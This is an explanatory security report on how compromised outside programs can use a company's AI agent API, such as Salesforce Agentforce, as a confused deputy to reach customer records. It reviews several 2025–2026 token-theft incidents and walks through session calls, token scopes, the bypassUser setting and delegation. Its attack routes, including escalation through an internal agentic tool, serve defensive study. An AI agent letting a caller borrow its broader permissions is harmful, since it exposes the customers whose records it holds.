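# Agent-mediated backdoors: how compromised external systems use AI agent APIs to reach enterprise data

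## Outside programs, AI agents and the data behind them

An agent-mediated backdoor is a route into a company's records through the company's own AI agent. An attacker takes over an outside program that the company trusts and uses that program's exchanges with the agent to read or change data.

An agent here is a language model connected to tools. The model receives a request in plain language and selects an operation that seems to fit, which ordinary software then runs on company data. For example, the agent might look up an order when a customer writes that a parcel is late, or change the address on file when a customer reports a move. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists the usual parts of an agent as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.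 It distinguishes agents from software that only generates text by their ability to act without continuous human intervention, often towards goals that nobody has fully specified.

Salesforce, whose software many companies use to keep their customer records, sells Agentforce, a product for building AI agents. Topics, actions and instructions drive these agents, according to Salesforce's *Build With Confidence*. An action is one operation the agent can run, such as looking up an order. A topic is a named job the agent may do, with its instructions and permitted actions. The names vary between products, and Salesforce renamed topics "subagents" in April 2026, according to its *Agentforce Technical Release Readiness* (2026). Salesforce counted 7.2 billion tasks by its AI agents and features in its latest fiscal quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period on a restated measure, according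 to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026).

Clients, which are outside programs such as a partner's portal or a chat application, open many of the conversations with an agent. Salesforce's *Agent API Developer Guide* gives four reasons to build a client: to put an agent on a website, to automate work that needs no screen, to attach an agent to platforms a company already uses, and to let one agent call another. Ozil's *Build Headless Agents with the Agent API* (2025) outlines a loan application in which a coordinating agent calls separate agents to check documents, score credit and analyse risk, some of them outside Salesforce. A scheduled job can start the exchange, so no person needs to be present at any point.

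The clients may themselves be AI systems. In December 2026 Salesforce introduced a plugin that connects its customer records to OpenAI's ChatGPT and autonomous agents, following similar links to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). A Salesforce executive told reporters that the permissions and controls a company has already set up "carry through" to these connections. How reassuring that is depends on how tight those permissions already were.

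A client can reach company data through two kinds of interface. The older kind, a data API, lets programs read and write records directly. The client names the record and the field, and the platform checks whether the client's account may access them. The newer kind, an agent API, is a web interface for conversation. The client starts a session, which is one conversation with its own identifier and remembered values, then sends messages and context and receives replies. The client doesn't need to know how the company stores its data, because the model works out from the text what to fetch.

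In a hypothetical example, a retailer runs a support agent with access to 2,000,000 customer records. A delivery company has a portal where people ask about their parcels, and the portal opens sessions with the retailer's agent to answer them. The portal is the client, and both companies intend it to send only parcel questions. But the same agent serves shoppers on the retailer's website, so it can also look up customers and change their details.

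### The calls of a session

An administrator must register the client before any conversation can start. Salesforce's *Get Started with the Agent API* describes the steps for Agentforce. The administrator creates an entry for the outside program, names a user account for it to run as, and selects its OAuth scopes, which are labels on a token that identify the interfaces it may be used for. The administrator then copies a key and a secret, which the program uses much as a person uses a username and password.

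1. The client sends its key and secret to the company's login address and receives a token, a string that proves its right to call an API. Salesforce's tokens are of the "bearer" type, so whoever holds one can usually use it.
2. The client starts a session. It presents the token, says which agent it wants, and supplies a random key with which the company can later find the conversation in the agent's logs. One setting in this call selects the running user, the account whose permissions apply when the agent acts. The reply contains a session identifier and a greeting.
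3. The client sends messages, which it numbers in order. Context variables can accompany the session: named values, such as a language or an email address, that the agent or its actions may use.
4. The agent's replies come back either whole or in fragments as the model produces them. A whole reply can take tens of seconds, Ozil warns, and Salesforce's *Agent API Considerations* puts the limit for a call at 120 seconds.
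5. The client ends the session. It may also send a rating of the agent's answers.

The agent keeps track of context throughout a session, according to Salesforce's *Agent API Session Lifecycle*, so a later message can build on an earlier one. Other vendors' sessions work in much the same way. For example, clients of Connectly, whose agents handle sales and customer support, start a session, send the customer's message, receive the response and close the session.

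In the sample conversation in Salesforce's *Agent API Examples*, the client sends one sentence asking for the support cases associated with a named person. The agent returns two, each with its number, subject, description, status and dates. One description is a complaint about an unfamiliar charge on a bill. Salesforce wrote the sample to show the format of the calls, and it shouldn't be judged as a model of good security. But the message contains only a name and a request, so the client, the agent's configuration or the permissions behind it must determine whether the requester should see those cases.

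The token does not identify who is running the caller's code today either, because it shows only that the caller has the string. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) states formally that if a token of this kind, *t*, stands for a set of privileges Priv(*t*), then anyone who holds *t* may exercise every privilege in Priv(*t*).

### What "backdoor" means here

Timo Kovala, a marketing architect at the consultancy Capgemini, points out in *How to Secure Agentforce* (Salesforce Ben, November 2025) that an outside system connected through the Agent API can start sessions, add context and send messages just as a person chatting with the agent can. A compromised system can therefore "use agents as a backdoor to access and manipulate Salesforce data". To limit the damage, Kovala recommends least privilege, which means giving each account, token and action only the permissions its task needs. Kovala also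 recommends tightly scoped topics, which means limiting an agent to a few narrow topics, each with few actions.

A compromised client is one that the company still trusts even though an attacker controls its credentials or code. In the invented example, an attacker might have copied the delivery portal's key and secret or altered its software. The retailer's platform would still receive valid tokens from a known partner. The agent becomes a backdoor when, working as its owner configured it, it gives the client access to records that the client could not have opened through the data API.

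Security researchers also use "backdoor" for a hidden trigger that an attacker has trained into a model, so that a certain phrase produces behaviour the attacker chose. Planted malware, by contrast, is malicious code that runs when a machine opens the file containing it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes trained triggers from malicious model files because safer file formats and scanning deal with part of the malicious code, while finding a trained trigger remains an open research problem. Kovala's backdoor requires neither, so it can work with an unmodified model on a clean machine.

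Kovala's article gives practical advice and cites no case of a hijacked client. The one incident it describes, a flaw that the security firm Noma found in 2025, began with hostile data submitted through a standard web form. The six agencies come closer with a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and a malicious actor then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow. The actor inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step. This scenario is also hypothetical, and its attacker enters through a tool that the agent uses, whereas Kovala's enters through a program that calls the agent. In both, the attacker compromises something of little value and gains the agent's authority.

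### The confused deputy

This pattern is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which turns source code into an executable program, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff gave the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could also record statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer learned the file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

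Hardy asked who had made the mistake. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct when written, and became wrong only when the staff added the licence. There was no obvious check to add, either. The compiler could not refuse to write to every file in that directory, since some people might have good reason to send output there. Refusing the billing file by name would mean adding a new rule for each sensitive file. Hardy thought the trouble was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the customer who ran it and authority from its licence, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

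A confused deputy is therefore a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a caller who lacks that authority. *Proof-of-Continuity* reduces the idea to four conditions. Let *U* be a user, *D* a deputy, and (*o*, *r*) a right *r* over an object *o*. A confused deputy occurs when

- (*o*, *r*) is not in Priv(*U*),
- (*o*, *r*) is in Priv(*D*),
- *U* sends *D* a request, and
- as a consequence of that request, *D* executes (*o*, *r*).

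No condition mentions compilers, and each has a counterpart in the retailer's case.

| Role | The compiler | The retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Caller without the right | Customer running the compiler | Compromised delivery portal |
| Deputy | Compiler | Support agent |
| Deputy's own authority | Licence to write in its directory | Permissions of the running user |
| What the caller supplies | A file name | A message, perhaps with context variables |
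| What the caller could not touch alone | Billing file | Customer records unrelated to its parcels |

Authentication (establishing who is asking) can succeed while authorisation (establishing what they may have) fails. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a properly logged-in employee who asks an agent to show all salaries. The agent is allowed to open the personnel database, but the employee is not. If the agent runs the query, it gives the employee data they are not allowed to see.

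Agents differ from compilers, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three changes: the choice of operation now depends on a prompt and on probability, authority is spread over people, operators, subagents and services, and the hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's response instead of as an explicit call. The third change does not describe a compromised client well, because the portal makes explicit calls with a valid token, just as Tymshare's customer issued an ordinary command. The attacker does not need to hide instructions in a document and hope that the agent reads it. In this respect the compromised client is closer to Hardy's original case than most attacks on agents are.

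The probabilistic choice makes the problem harder to repair. Hardy's colleagues added a command that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using, but they soon had applications that needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A customer with no right to the billing file would then have had no reference to give the compiler. Both remedies assume a deputy that can reliably tell which party it is acting for. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model cannot be relied on for this because it makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. He calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models'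 training also generally does not teach them to question the authority of whoever sends the prompt. David C recommends limits outside the model, and passes on a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to a party's own while it processes that party's information. Under that rule, the retailer's agent could do no more during a portal session than the portal is allowed to do.

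### Wider and narrower access

An agent's reach is the set of records that a session can cause to be read or changed. It depends on the running user's permissions and on what the agent's actions can do with the values a client can supply. This reach determines whether a compromised client can get more through the agent than it could without it.

An outside program can reach more data through an agent than through the data API if the agent's account has broader permissions. Suppose the delivery company's account can use the data API to read only the status of parcels it carries. The agent serves all of the retailer's shoppers, and its account can read all 2,000,000 customer records. If a portal session runs under the agent's account, and one of the available actions finds a customer by name, the portal can be used to look up any customer.

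An agent's actions can also make access narrower than a data API would. A data API typically returns many records per query, with any field the account may read, whereas an agent can perform only the operations its builders gave it. If the portal's only available action returns the status of one parcel for one order number, no wording of the message will produce a phone number, even if the running user may read phone numbers. The agent is also slow: at ten seconds a reply, one session would need about 231 days to ask about 2,000,000 orders in turn. This slowness alone is weak protection, since an attacker who could keep a hundred sessions open at once would finish in a little over two days.

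Limiting an agent to a few actions does not limit the values a caller may put into them. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes "capability gating", which decides what tools an agent has, from authorisation of each call with its concrete values, such as whether this client may look up this order. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three widely used toolkits for building agents (LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) and found that, by default, all of them restrict the tools but none checks the values against a fixed policy before the tool runs, so a company that wants such a check has to add it.

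How much an attacker gains from the agent depends on what the stolen token already gives access to. Under Salesforce's setup instructions, the administrator gives the client a scope labelled "Manage user data via APIs" as well as one for chatbot services. An attacker with that token may be able to bypass the agent and call the data API directly, with the permissions of the client's own account. The instructions require only that this account have "at least API Only access", so it can be very restricted. The more restricted it is, the more an attacker gains by going through an agent that runs under an account with broader permissions.

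## How attackers take over a connected system

The delivery portal in the retailer's example is invented, but between August 2025 and October 2026 attackers broke into several real companies whose software had trusted connections to their customers' systems. In most of these cases, the company had stored working tokens for those systems, so the attackers did not have to get past the customers' own defences.

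A supplier that works with its customers' records needs a token from each customer so that its program can fetch data without anyone logging in, and it may keep all these tokens in one place. Most of these tokens use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant access without handing over a password. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), a stolen OAuth token works without the password, keeps working after the user changes it, and often covers email, files and calendars together.

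### Tokens that open the records directly

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn visitors' questions into sales leads in Salesforce. Its owner, Salesloft, advertises more than 5,000 customers, according to Krebs on Security (2025). The attack started in Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies keep source code. Intruders had access to the account between March and June 2025, and they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs, according to Salesloft's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then entered Drift's account on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform, and took the OAuth tokens that Drift used to access its customers' other software. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft did not explain how the intruders got into either account or why it kept the tokens in the cloud.

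The thieves used the tokens on Salesforce systems from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the queries they ran. The thieves counted a customer's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then copied the records. One query requested up to 10,000 support cases. Afterwards they searched the copies for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service, any of which might give them access to another system. On 9 August they also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

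Google's Larsen told CyberScoop that the company knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations" and that the thieves had used a script to automate the copying. Some of those organisations may not have lost data. The thieves didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's platform because they used valid tokens from an application that each customer had approved. They also took tokens for many other services that customers had linked to Salesloft, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security.

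The attack on Klue ten months later followed much the same course. Klue sells software that gives sales teams information about their competitors. To do this, it connects to its customers' customer relationship management (CRM) systems, which hold a company's contacts, deals and support history. On 12 June 2026, Klue detected an intruder in its backend systems. CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* reports that Klue's chief executive blamed a compromised "legacy credential" belonging to an integration service. Huntress, a security firm among the victims, said Klue had created the credential to try out an integration, then abandoned it and left the credential active.

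The intruder stole customers' tokens for Salesforce, HubSpot, Google Drive, Slack and other services from the backend, then used scripts to copy CRM records in bulk, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* that FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, sent to its member firms. More than a dozen organisations confirmed that they were affected. Several of them sell security products, including LastPass, BeyondTrust and Recorded Future, but their expertise did not protect them once a supplier had lost their tokens. The copying ran for roughly 24 hours, with one burst of nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes, according to figures from the security firm ReliaQuest that CRN reported. ReliaQuest called the method "repeatable, effective, and now widely adopted" and predicted more of it in 2026.

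The stolen records were mostly names, work emails, phone numbers, price quotes and sales notes. The intruder took business contacts and sales records from HackerOne, a platform that researchers use to report security flaws to software makers. But HackerOne forbids staff to store customers' vulnerability data in the CRM system, and its preliminary investigation found no sign that the intruder had reached any of that data, according to its *Security Advisory*.

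The attackers in the Drift and Klue cases did not need to talk to an AI agent. Drift is a chatbot, but the attackers stole its tokens and queried the data API directly. The two cases show how often attackers compromise trusted clients and how many companies' data one supplier's tokens can give access to, but they are not evidence that attackers use agents to reach the data.

### An AI tool with too much access

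Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, was exposed through one employee's use of an AI product. In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a workspace where people could make documents, spreadsheets and presentations with the help of AI agents. One feature let the agents act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel was not a customer, but its settings appear to have let the employee grant an outside product broad permissions in the company's Google Workspace.

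Around February 2026, a Context.ai employee's computer was infected with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals saved logins. Trend Micro reported that the employee had downloaded cheat scripts for the game Roblox. In March, the attacker used the stolen logins to enter Context.ai's AWS environment and probably took users' OAuth tokens there. Context.ai noticed the intrusion that month, hired investigators and shut the environment down. It didn't learn about the tokens until April, after Vercel supplied information.

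According to Vercel (2026), the attacker went from the employee's Google account to the employee's Vercel account and then into Vercel's internal systems, where they decrypted customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys for other services. The attacker obtained only variables labelled "non-sensitive", but Vercel applied that label to every variable that a customer had not explicitly marked as sensitive, so many real credentials could have had it. Trend Micro estimates that a single project commonly has 10 to 30 variables.

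Vercel gives no count of victims. It first identified a "limited subset" of customers and later found a small number of additional accounts. Vercel disclosed the incident on 19 April, but one customer reported that OpenAI had warned them on 10 April about a leaked key they had kept only in Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single public report, not as proof of when Vercel knew. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

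The employee granted the wide permissions so that Context.ai's agents could work across several applications. An assistant meant to help with anything can plausibly request access to everything, whereas a parcel portal needs access only to parcels. None of the companies involved describes the attacker giving instructions to the agents, but whoever steals an assistant's token gets the same access the assistant had. Many companies may not notice such grants. *The Composio Breach* (Kapoor, 2026) cites a survey by Material, a firm that sells software for monitoring them, in which 45% of security teams were not actively managing which applications had OAuth access.

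### Composio and the monitoring tool

The Composio incident of May 2026 is closer to this report's subject because an AI tool was part of the attacker's path. Composio connects AI agents to other software. When someone wants an agent to work with a GitHub or Gmail account, Composio can store the token and run the operations the agent requests. It is the same kind of supplier as Salesloft and Klue, except that it serves agents.

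Composio (2026) describes a climb in four steps:

1. The attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns that a language model had generated, and gained a foothold in an internal agentic tool. Composio used this tool to monitor its infrastructure and report failing connectors, the pieces of software that link it to outside services.
2. The attacker "abused the tool" to obtain elevated access to automated remediation systems, which repair errors in the connectors.
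3. The attacker registered malicious tool definitions in Composio's sandbox, an isolated environment where operations for agents run. A tool definition describes an operation that an agent can call.
4. Further steps of the same kind let the attacker run any code they liked inside the sandbox.

Composio's attacker found a way from a tool that monitored and reported failures, which seems safe to give an AI system, to automation that could change Composio's connectors. Composio does not explain how the two were linked, but the automation may have used the monitoring tool's reports to identify connectors that needed repair. The six cyber security agencies described a hypothetical attacker who gained a procurement agent's authority through a low-risk tool, and Composio's account describes a real attacker who gained greater access in a similar way.

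The attack exposed 5,001 GitHub connections, 12 Gmail connections and a few dozen others, some of them Composio's own test accounts. Composio puts the total at about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies it had about 1.7 million. One of the GitHub tokens belonged to Composio and gave access to its production source code. In response, Composio obfuscated the code, starting with its login systems, and took its customer dashboard offline while it did so.

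The attacker also "likely had access to" a cache of 5,241 API keys, which customers' programs use to identify themselves to Composio. The company revoked the keys as a precaution, but as of 27 May it had not confirmed that the attacker copied any. Kapoor adds these keys to the connections that Composio lists as leaked and counts 10,242 "doors". The total is a fair measure of what Composio had to worry about, but it includes keys that the attacker may not have copied.

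#### What came first

Composio gives two descriptions of how the attacker got in and does not connect them. In the first, the attacker had a foothold in the monitoring tool. In the second, the attacker stole OAuth tokens for certain employees' Gmail accounts and used them to enter "auxiliary systems" through magic links. A magic link is a one-time login link emailed in place of a password, so anyone who can read the mailbox can log in.

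In Kapoor's account, the Gmail theft came first. The attacker used a stolen token to open an employee's inbox, then used a magic link from the inbox to enter the monitoring tool, and the rest of the attack followed. This may be right, but Composio does not give that order or list the monitoring tool among the systems the attacker entered by magic link. It also says the attacker abused the Gmail method "from our staging system", a copy of the product used for testing, which would fit an attacker who was already inside a test system before turning to the mailboxes. How the attacker stole the Gmail tokens is also unexplained.

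The attacker held employees' Gmail tokens, used magic links, and gained control of an agentic tool, but the order of these steps and how the attacker took control of the tool are not established. They may have logged in as an employee, exploited an ordinary software flaw, or written text that the model followed. Only the last would fit the confused deputy pattern, in which someone persuades an agent to misuse its authority. Composio's phrase "brute-forcing many combinations of exploits" is too general to identify the method. The incident is good evidence that attackers can reach more privileged systems through an agentic tool, but weak evidence about whether they can do so by persuading the model.

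#### The customers' customers

The damage could also spread to companies that had built their own agents on Composio. Hyperagent, an AI agent service, found unusual activity in its Composio account on 23 May and switched off every integration that ran through it. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) gives 06:00 UTC on 21 May as the earliest possible start of the exposure. Composio had told customers to check their GitHub activity for a period that began about two hours later, from 1:05 to 9:15 a.m. Pacific time. Hyperagent had no confirmation that anyone had misused its customers' tokens.

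Mintlify, another Composio customer, warned that the intruder might have accessed credentials for integrations in its Slack agent and workflow product. Its GitHub and GitLab integrations were safe because they had never gone through Composio. People who connected an account to either company's agent might not have known that Composio existed, even though it could have been holding their token.

### A leaked key to an agent platform

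On 10 October 2026 an attacker used a leaked master key to access LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an internal system whose agents proposed code changes on GitHub. LiteLLM makes open-source software that lets developers call many companies' language models through one interface. It had accidentally published the key in a configuration file 136 days earlier, on 27 May. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but they never revoked the master key, according to Wang (2026) in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

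The platform needed a GitHub token so its agents could submit changes. LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The attacker extracted this token and gained owner-level access to all the company's code. They then ran automated jobs that sent out two engineers' tokens, which took about a minute according to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

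On 21 October the attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM that stole the credentials of people who installed it. Normally a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, had to approve each release. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. The malicious version was available for under two hours on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads.

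LiteLLM's agents only needed to propose changes, but their token allowed them to alter everything. An attacker might have done a great deal of harm by giving those agents instructions. Wang reports that the attacker instead took the token from the platform and used it without the agents. Wang does not say whether the attacker also sent any agent a message.

### Stolen data access and stolen agent access

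A thief who steals data-API access can open records directly, within the permissions of the account behind the token. Stolen agent access lets the thief start agent sessions, and what they get depends on what the agent can access. The five incidents differ in how close the attackers came to getting agent access.

| Incident | Way in | What the stolen credentials opened | Part an agent played |
|---|---|---|---|
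| Drift, August 2025 | GitHub account, then AWS | Salesforce records and some mailboxes, directly | None |
| Klue, June 2026 | Disused credential | CRM records, directly | None |
| Context.ai and Vercel, disclosed April 2026 | Malware on an employee's computer | A Google account, then Vercel's systems | The employee granted wide access so that agents could use it |
| Composio, May 2026 | Unsettled | Thousands of customers' connections | An internal agentic tool was on the attacker's path |
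| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Master key in a public file | An agent platform, then GitHub | The platform held the owner's token |

These incidents support the premise of Kovala's warning, that attackers take over trusted clients, but they don't confirm the rest of it. The warning's central step is an attacker using a stolen client credential to converse with a company's agent, and no attacker does that in these accounts.

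Attackers with a good data-API token have little reason to use an agent. The intruder in the Klue case ran nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes, while an agent that takes ten seconds to reply would answer only 90 questions in that time. One of the Drift queries could return 10,000 support cases, which would take nearly 28 hours to collect from the agent if each reply covered a single case. But if companies respond to Drift and Klue by restricting what their suppliers' tokens can read, and leave broad permissions on the accounts their agents run under, the agent will become the easier way in.

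Hijacked conversations may also be harder to recognise than bulk copying. According to Krebs on Security, Joshua Wright of the security firm Counter Hack argues that attackers who use legitimate tokens often escape detection because they stay within the user's existing access. A few hundred questions to a support agent from a known partner would look even more ordinary than a script downloading a customer database. Such attacks could therefore have happened without appearing in these five accounts, though the difficulty of detecting them isn't evidence that they have.

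Attackers already look for AI credentials in what they steal. According to Wang, the attacker who compromised LiteLLM searched its internal systems mainly for tokens that give access to model suppliers. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the malicious release, the attacker was also testing AWS logins stolen from LiteLLM's users to see which AI models they could run. Credentials like these let someone run models on another person's account, but do not in themselves give access to a company's customer records.

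A client's key and secret for an agent API could leak as these tokens did, from a supplier's cloud storage, a forgotten test or a file published by mistake.

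## Whose permissions a session carries

If a thief has a client's key and secret, what they can get from an agent depends on the user accounts the company chose earlier. Salesforce's documented set-up uses two such accounts, one for the client and one for the agent, and a setting in the client's own request selects between them.

### From the secret to the running user

Exchanging a key and secret for a token is called the client credentials flow, an OAuth procedure for programs that log in without a person present. The token represents the account that the administrator entered in the "Run As" field.

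The client's request to start a session includes a setting called bypassUser. The session runs as the user assigned to the agent if the setting is true, and as the token's user, which in this flow is the Run As account, if it is false. Salesforce uses true in its example and adds that other cases may need a different value. The delivery portal may have asked its visitor for a password, but the retailer's platform receives only the portal's credentials, which don't prove which shopper is asking.

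Suppose the portal's Run As account can read only the status of the 50,000 parcels the delivery company is carrying, while the agent's user can read every customer record. An attacker who has taken over the portal asks the agent for the phone number of a customer who has never used the delivery company. With bypassUser set to true, the lookup runs under the agent's user and returns the number. With it set to false, the lookup runs under the Run As account and finds nothing. Questions about the status of the parcels work with either setting.

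False is the safer value here, but it protects the retailer only if the attacker cannot change it. The client writes the request, and Salesforce's set-up guide and sample calls don't mention a way for the company to lock the value. An attacker who controls the portal's code could therefore change false to true. Unless a test shows that the platform refuses the change, the retailer should assume that a compromised client can use whichever account has more access.

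Setting the value to false also doesn't separate one shopper's access from another's. All shoppers on the portal share the same token user, so the attacker can ask about all 50,000 parcels, although each shopper should see only their own.

### Whether the token also opens the data API

"Manage user data via APIs" ("api") is the relevant scope among the four OAuth scopes in the set-up guide, and the guide's sample token includes it. According to Salesforce's *Scope Parameter Values*, "api" gives access to the user's account through interfaces such as the REST API and Bulk API 2.0. Both are data APIs, and Bulk API 2.0 is designed for large volumes of records.

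A thief could therefore probably use the portal's token to query data directly, without going through the agent. SailPoint's *Salesforce Permissions Reference* describes an integration that queries support cases and email messages through the REST API. It uses the same client credentials flow and the same kind of Run As account, and requires only the "api" scope. The Agent API needs signed JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), and *Use JWT-Based Access Tokens to Authenticate for REST API Calls* reports that Salesforce's Winter '24 release made these usable for REST calls. Salesforce also documents nearly the same set-up for the REST interface of its analytics product, Tableau Next. Together these sources document every part of the route, but none describes a test of an agent client's token on the data API.

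It's possible to write down what a compromised client gains in total. Let *A* be the records that the agent's user may access, *R* the records that the Run As account may access, and *T* the records that the agent's actions can touch. If the actions respect the running user's permissions, the client can reach:

- *A* ∩ *T* through the agent, with bypassUser set to true
- *R* ∩ *T* through the agent, with bypassUser set to false
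- *R* directly, if the token includes "api"

The total is (*A* ∩ *T*) ∪ *R*. Removing "api" reduces this to (*A* ∪ *R*) ∩ *T*, because every request then has to go through one of the agent's actions. This makes little difference to the retailer, since *R* contains only parcel statuses and nearly all the exposure comes from *A*. It would matter much more if the administrator had reused an old integration account that could read the whole database. If "api" were still granted, the thief could then download 2,000,000 records in bulk without sending the agent a message.

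Salesforce recommends the narrowest possible scopes in its guide to integration patterns for agents, and advises that a client that only calls an agent should have no data access beyond what the agent requires. But the set-up guide includes the "api" scope and doesn't explain whether agent calls would fail without it. Palo Alto Networks' *Onboard Salesforce Agentforce to SaaS Agent Security*, which gives instructions for a security product, specifies the same four scopes. Companies that follow these instructions may be issuing broader tokens than they need. The simplest way to find out is to remove "api" in a test environment.

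The patterns guide also recommends accepting logins only from listed internet addresses. This stops a thief who copies the key and secret to another machine, but not one who works from the portal's own servers.

OpenAI separates the two kinds of access by default. Tokens for its Workspace Agents interface work only for operations on that interface, according to OpenAI's *Authenticate with Workspace Agent access tokens*. Someone who stole one could trigger an agent but couldn't use the token on OpenAI's other interfaces. The harm they could do would still depend on what the agent itself can access.

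### A shared account

Both accounts in Salesforce's set-up are shared service accounts, meaning many people's requests run under one identity. With a shared account, a scheduled job can run at night with nobody logged in, and a retailer doesn't have to create an account in its customer database for every shopper.

AWS supports the same design in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, and recommends it for data that the whole organisation may see. The agent gets broad access and has to filter the results for each user. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* calls this filtering a single point of failure, because an attacker who manipulates the agent or finds a bug in the filter can get the full dataset. If the filter relies on a customer number that the client supplies, an attacker who has compromised the client may only need to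 supply a different number.

Companies can also create a shared account without intending to. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, the employee who makes an agent can connect it to another service with their own login, which the agent uses for everybody. Microsoft warns that a user might retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits, which is the confused deputy problem again. Copilot Studio allows both makers' and users' credentials by default. Microsoft suggests using the maker's credentials for low-risk jobs, such as finding a support team's phone number from a postal code, and the user's own for restricted data.

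### The end user's own permissions

An administrator can turn off makers' credentials in Copilot Studio, and the change applies immediately to every existing agent in the environment. Each tool then asks the user to sign in and runs with that user's permissions. As a result, agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail, because no user is there to sign in. Users can sign in to tools through Microsoft Teams or a company's own website, but not through a mobile app or the Azure Bot Service channels.

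Salesforce now prescribes users' own permissions for outside agents that connect through Headless 360, a product that makes its platform available without a browser. These agents can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. Salesforce's *Headless Doesn’t Mean Ungoverned* allows one login method, the OAuth authorization code flow with PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). It works as follows:

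1. The client invents a random string, keeps it, and sends a value derived from it when it directs the user to the login page.
2. The user logs in and approves the connection, and the platform returns a one-time code.
3. The client sends back the code with the original string. The platform checks that the string matches the earlier value, then issues a token for that user.

Someone who intercepts the code can't exchange it without the string, and the client needs no permanent secret. Salesforce chose this method partly because programs on people's own computers can't store a secret safely. Salesforce rules out the client credentials flow because all calls would run as one identity, so per-user permissions and the record of who did what would be lost.

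The set-up guide for the Agent API still uses the client credentials flow, although it allows any flow that produces a JWT-based token. Headless 360 gives an outside agent access to the platform's tools, while the Agent API lets an outside program talk to an agent inside the platform. But Salesforce's objection to a single shared identity applies equally to the Agent API, and the patterns guide's example is a mortgage portal that logs in with client credentials.

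A session that runs as the user can do only what that user may do, but this can still be far more than the task needs. In Salesforce's example, an outside agent has to read accounts, contacts and case histories. If it runs with a customer service representative's permissions, it can also see sales in progress, billing data and internal notes. A compromised client gets all of this for every person whose token it holds. PKCE doesn't help at that stage, because it protects the login, not the token the client has already received.

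### Delegation

In delegation, the token identifies both the user and the agent, and the session is meant to do only what both are permitted to do. If *P*(*u*) is the set of user *u*'s permissions, and *C* is the largest set the company allows the agent, the session gets *P*(*u*) ∩ *C*.

WorkOS's *Your AI agent shouldn't inherit your admin's permissions* (2026) gives an example from the company's own product, which handles logins and permissions for software companies and is in early access. A sales agent can have at most two permissions, to read customer records and to send email. When it acts for a sales vice-president, who can also change records and handle billing, its session still gets only those two permissions. If it acts for a support representative who can only read records, the session can't send email.

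These permissions cover types of operation. WorkOS points out that they can allow an agent to read customer records without specifying which ones. If the retailer gave both its shoppers and its agent permission to "read orders", the intersection of the two would be "read orders", and a separate control would have to limit each shopper to their own orders.

Delegation often relies on token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised in RFC 8693. A program presents a token that represents the user and receives a new one for a particular service. It can also present a second token, for the actor, to show who is working on the user's behalf. AWS describes an exchange of this kind with Salesforce as the destination:

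1. An employee signs in to a chat application, which receives a signed token that includes the employee's department.
2. The application sends the employee's question and token to AgentCore. AgentCore checks the signature, expiry date and department, and rejects a bad request before any of the agent's code runs.
3. AgentCore's identity service ties the request to that employee and that agent, then exchanges the employee's identity for a Salesforce token.
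4. The agent queries Salesforce with the new token, and Salesforce returns only the records that the employee may see.

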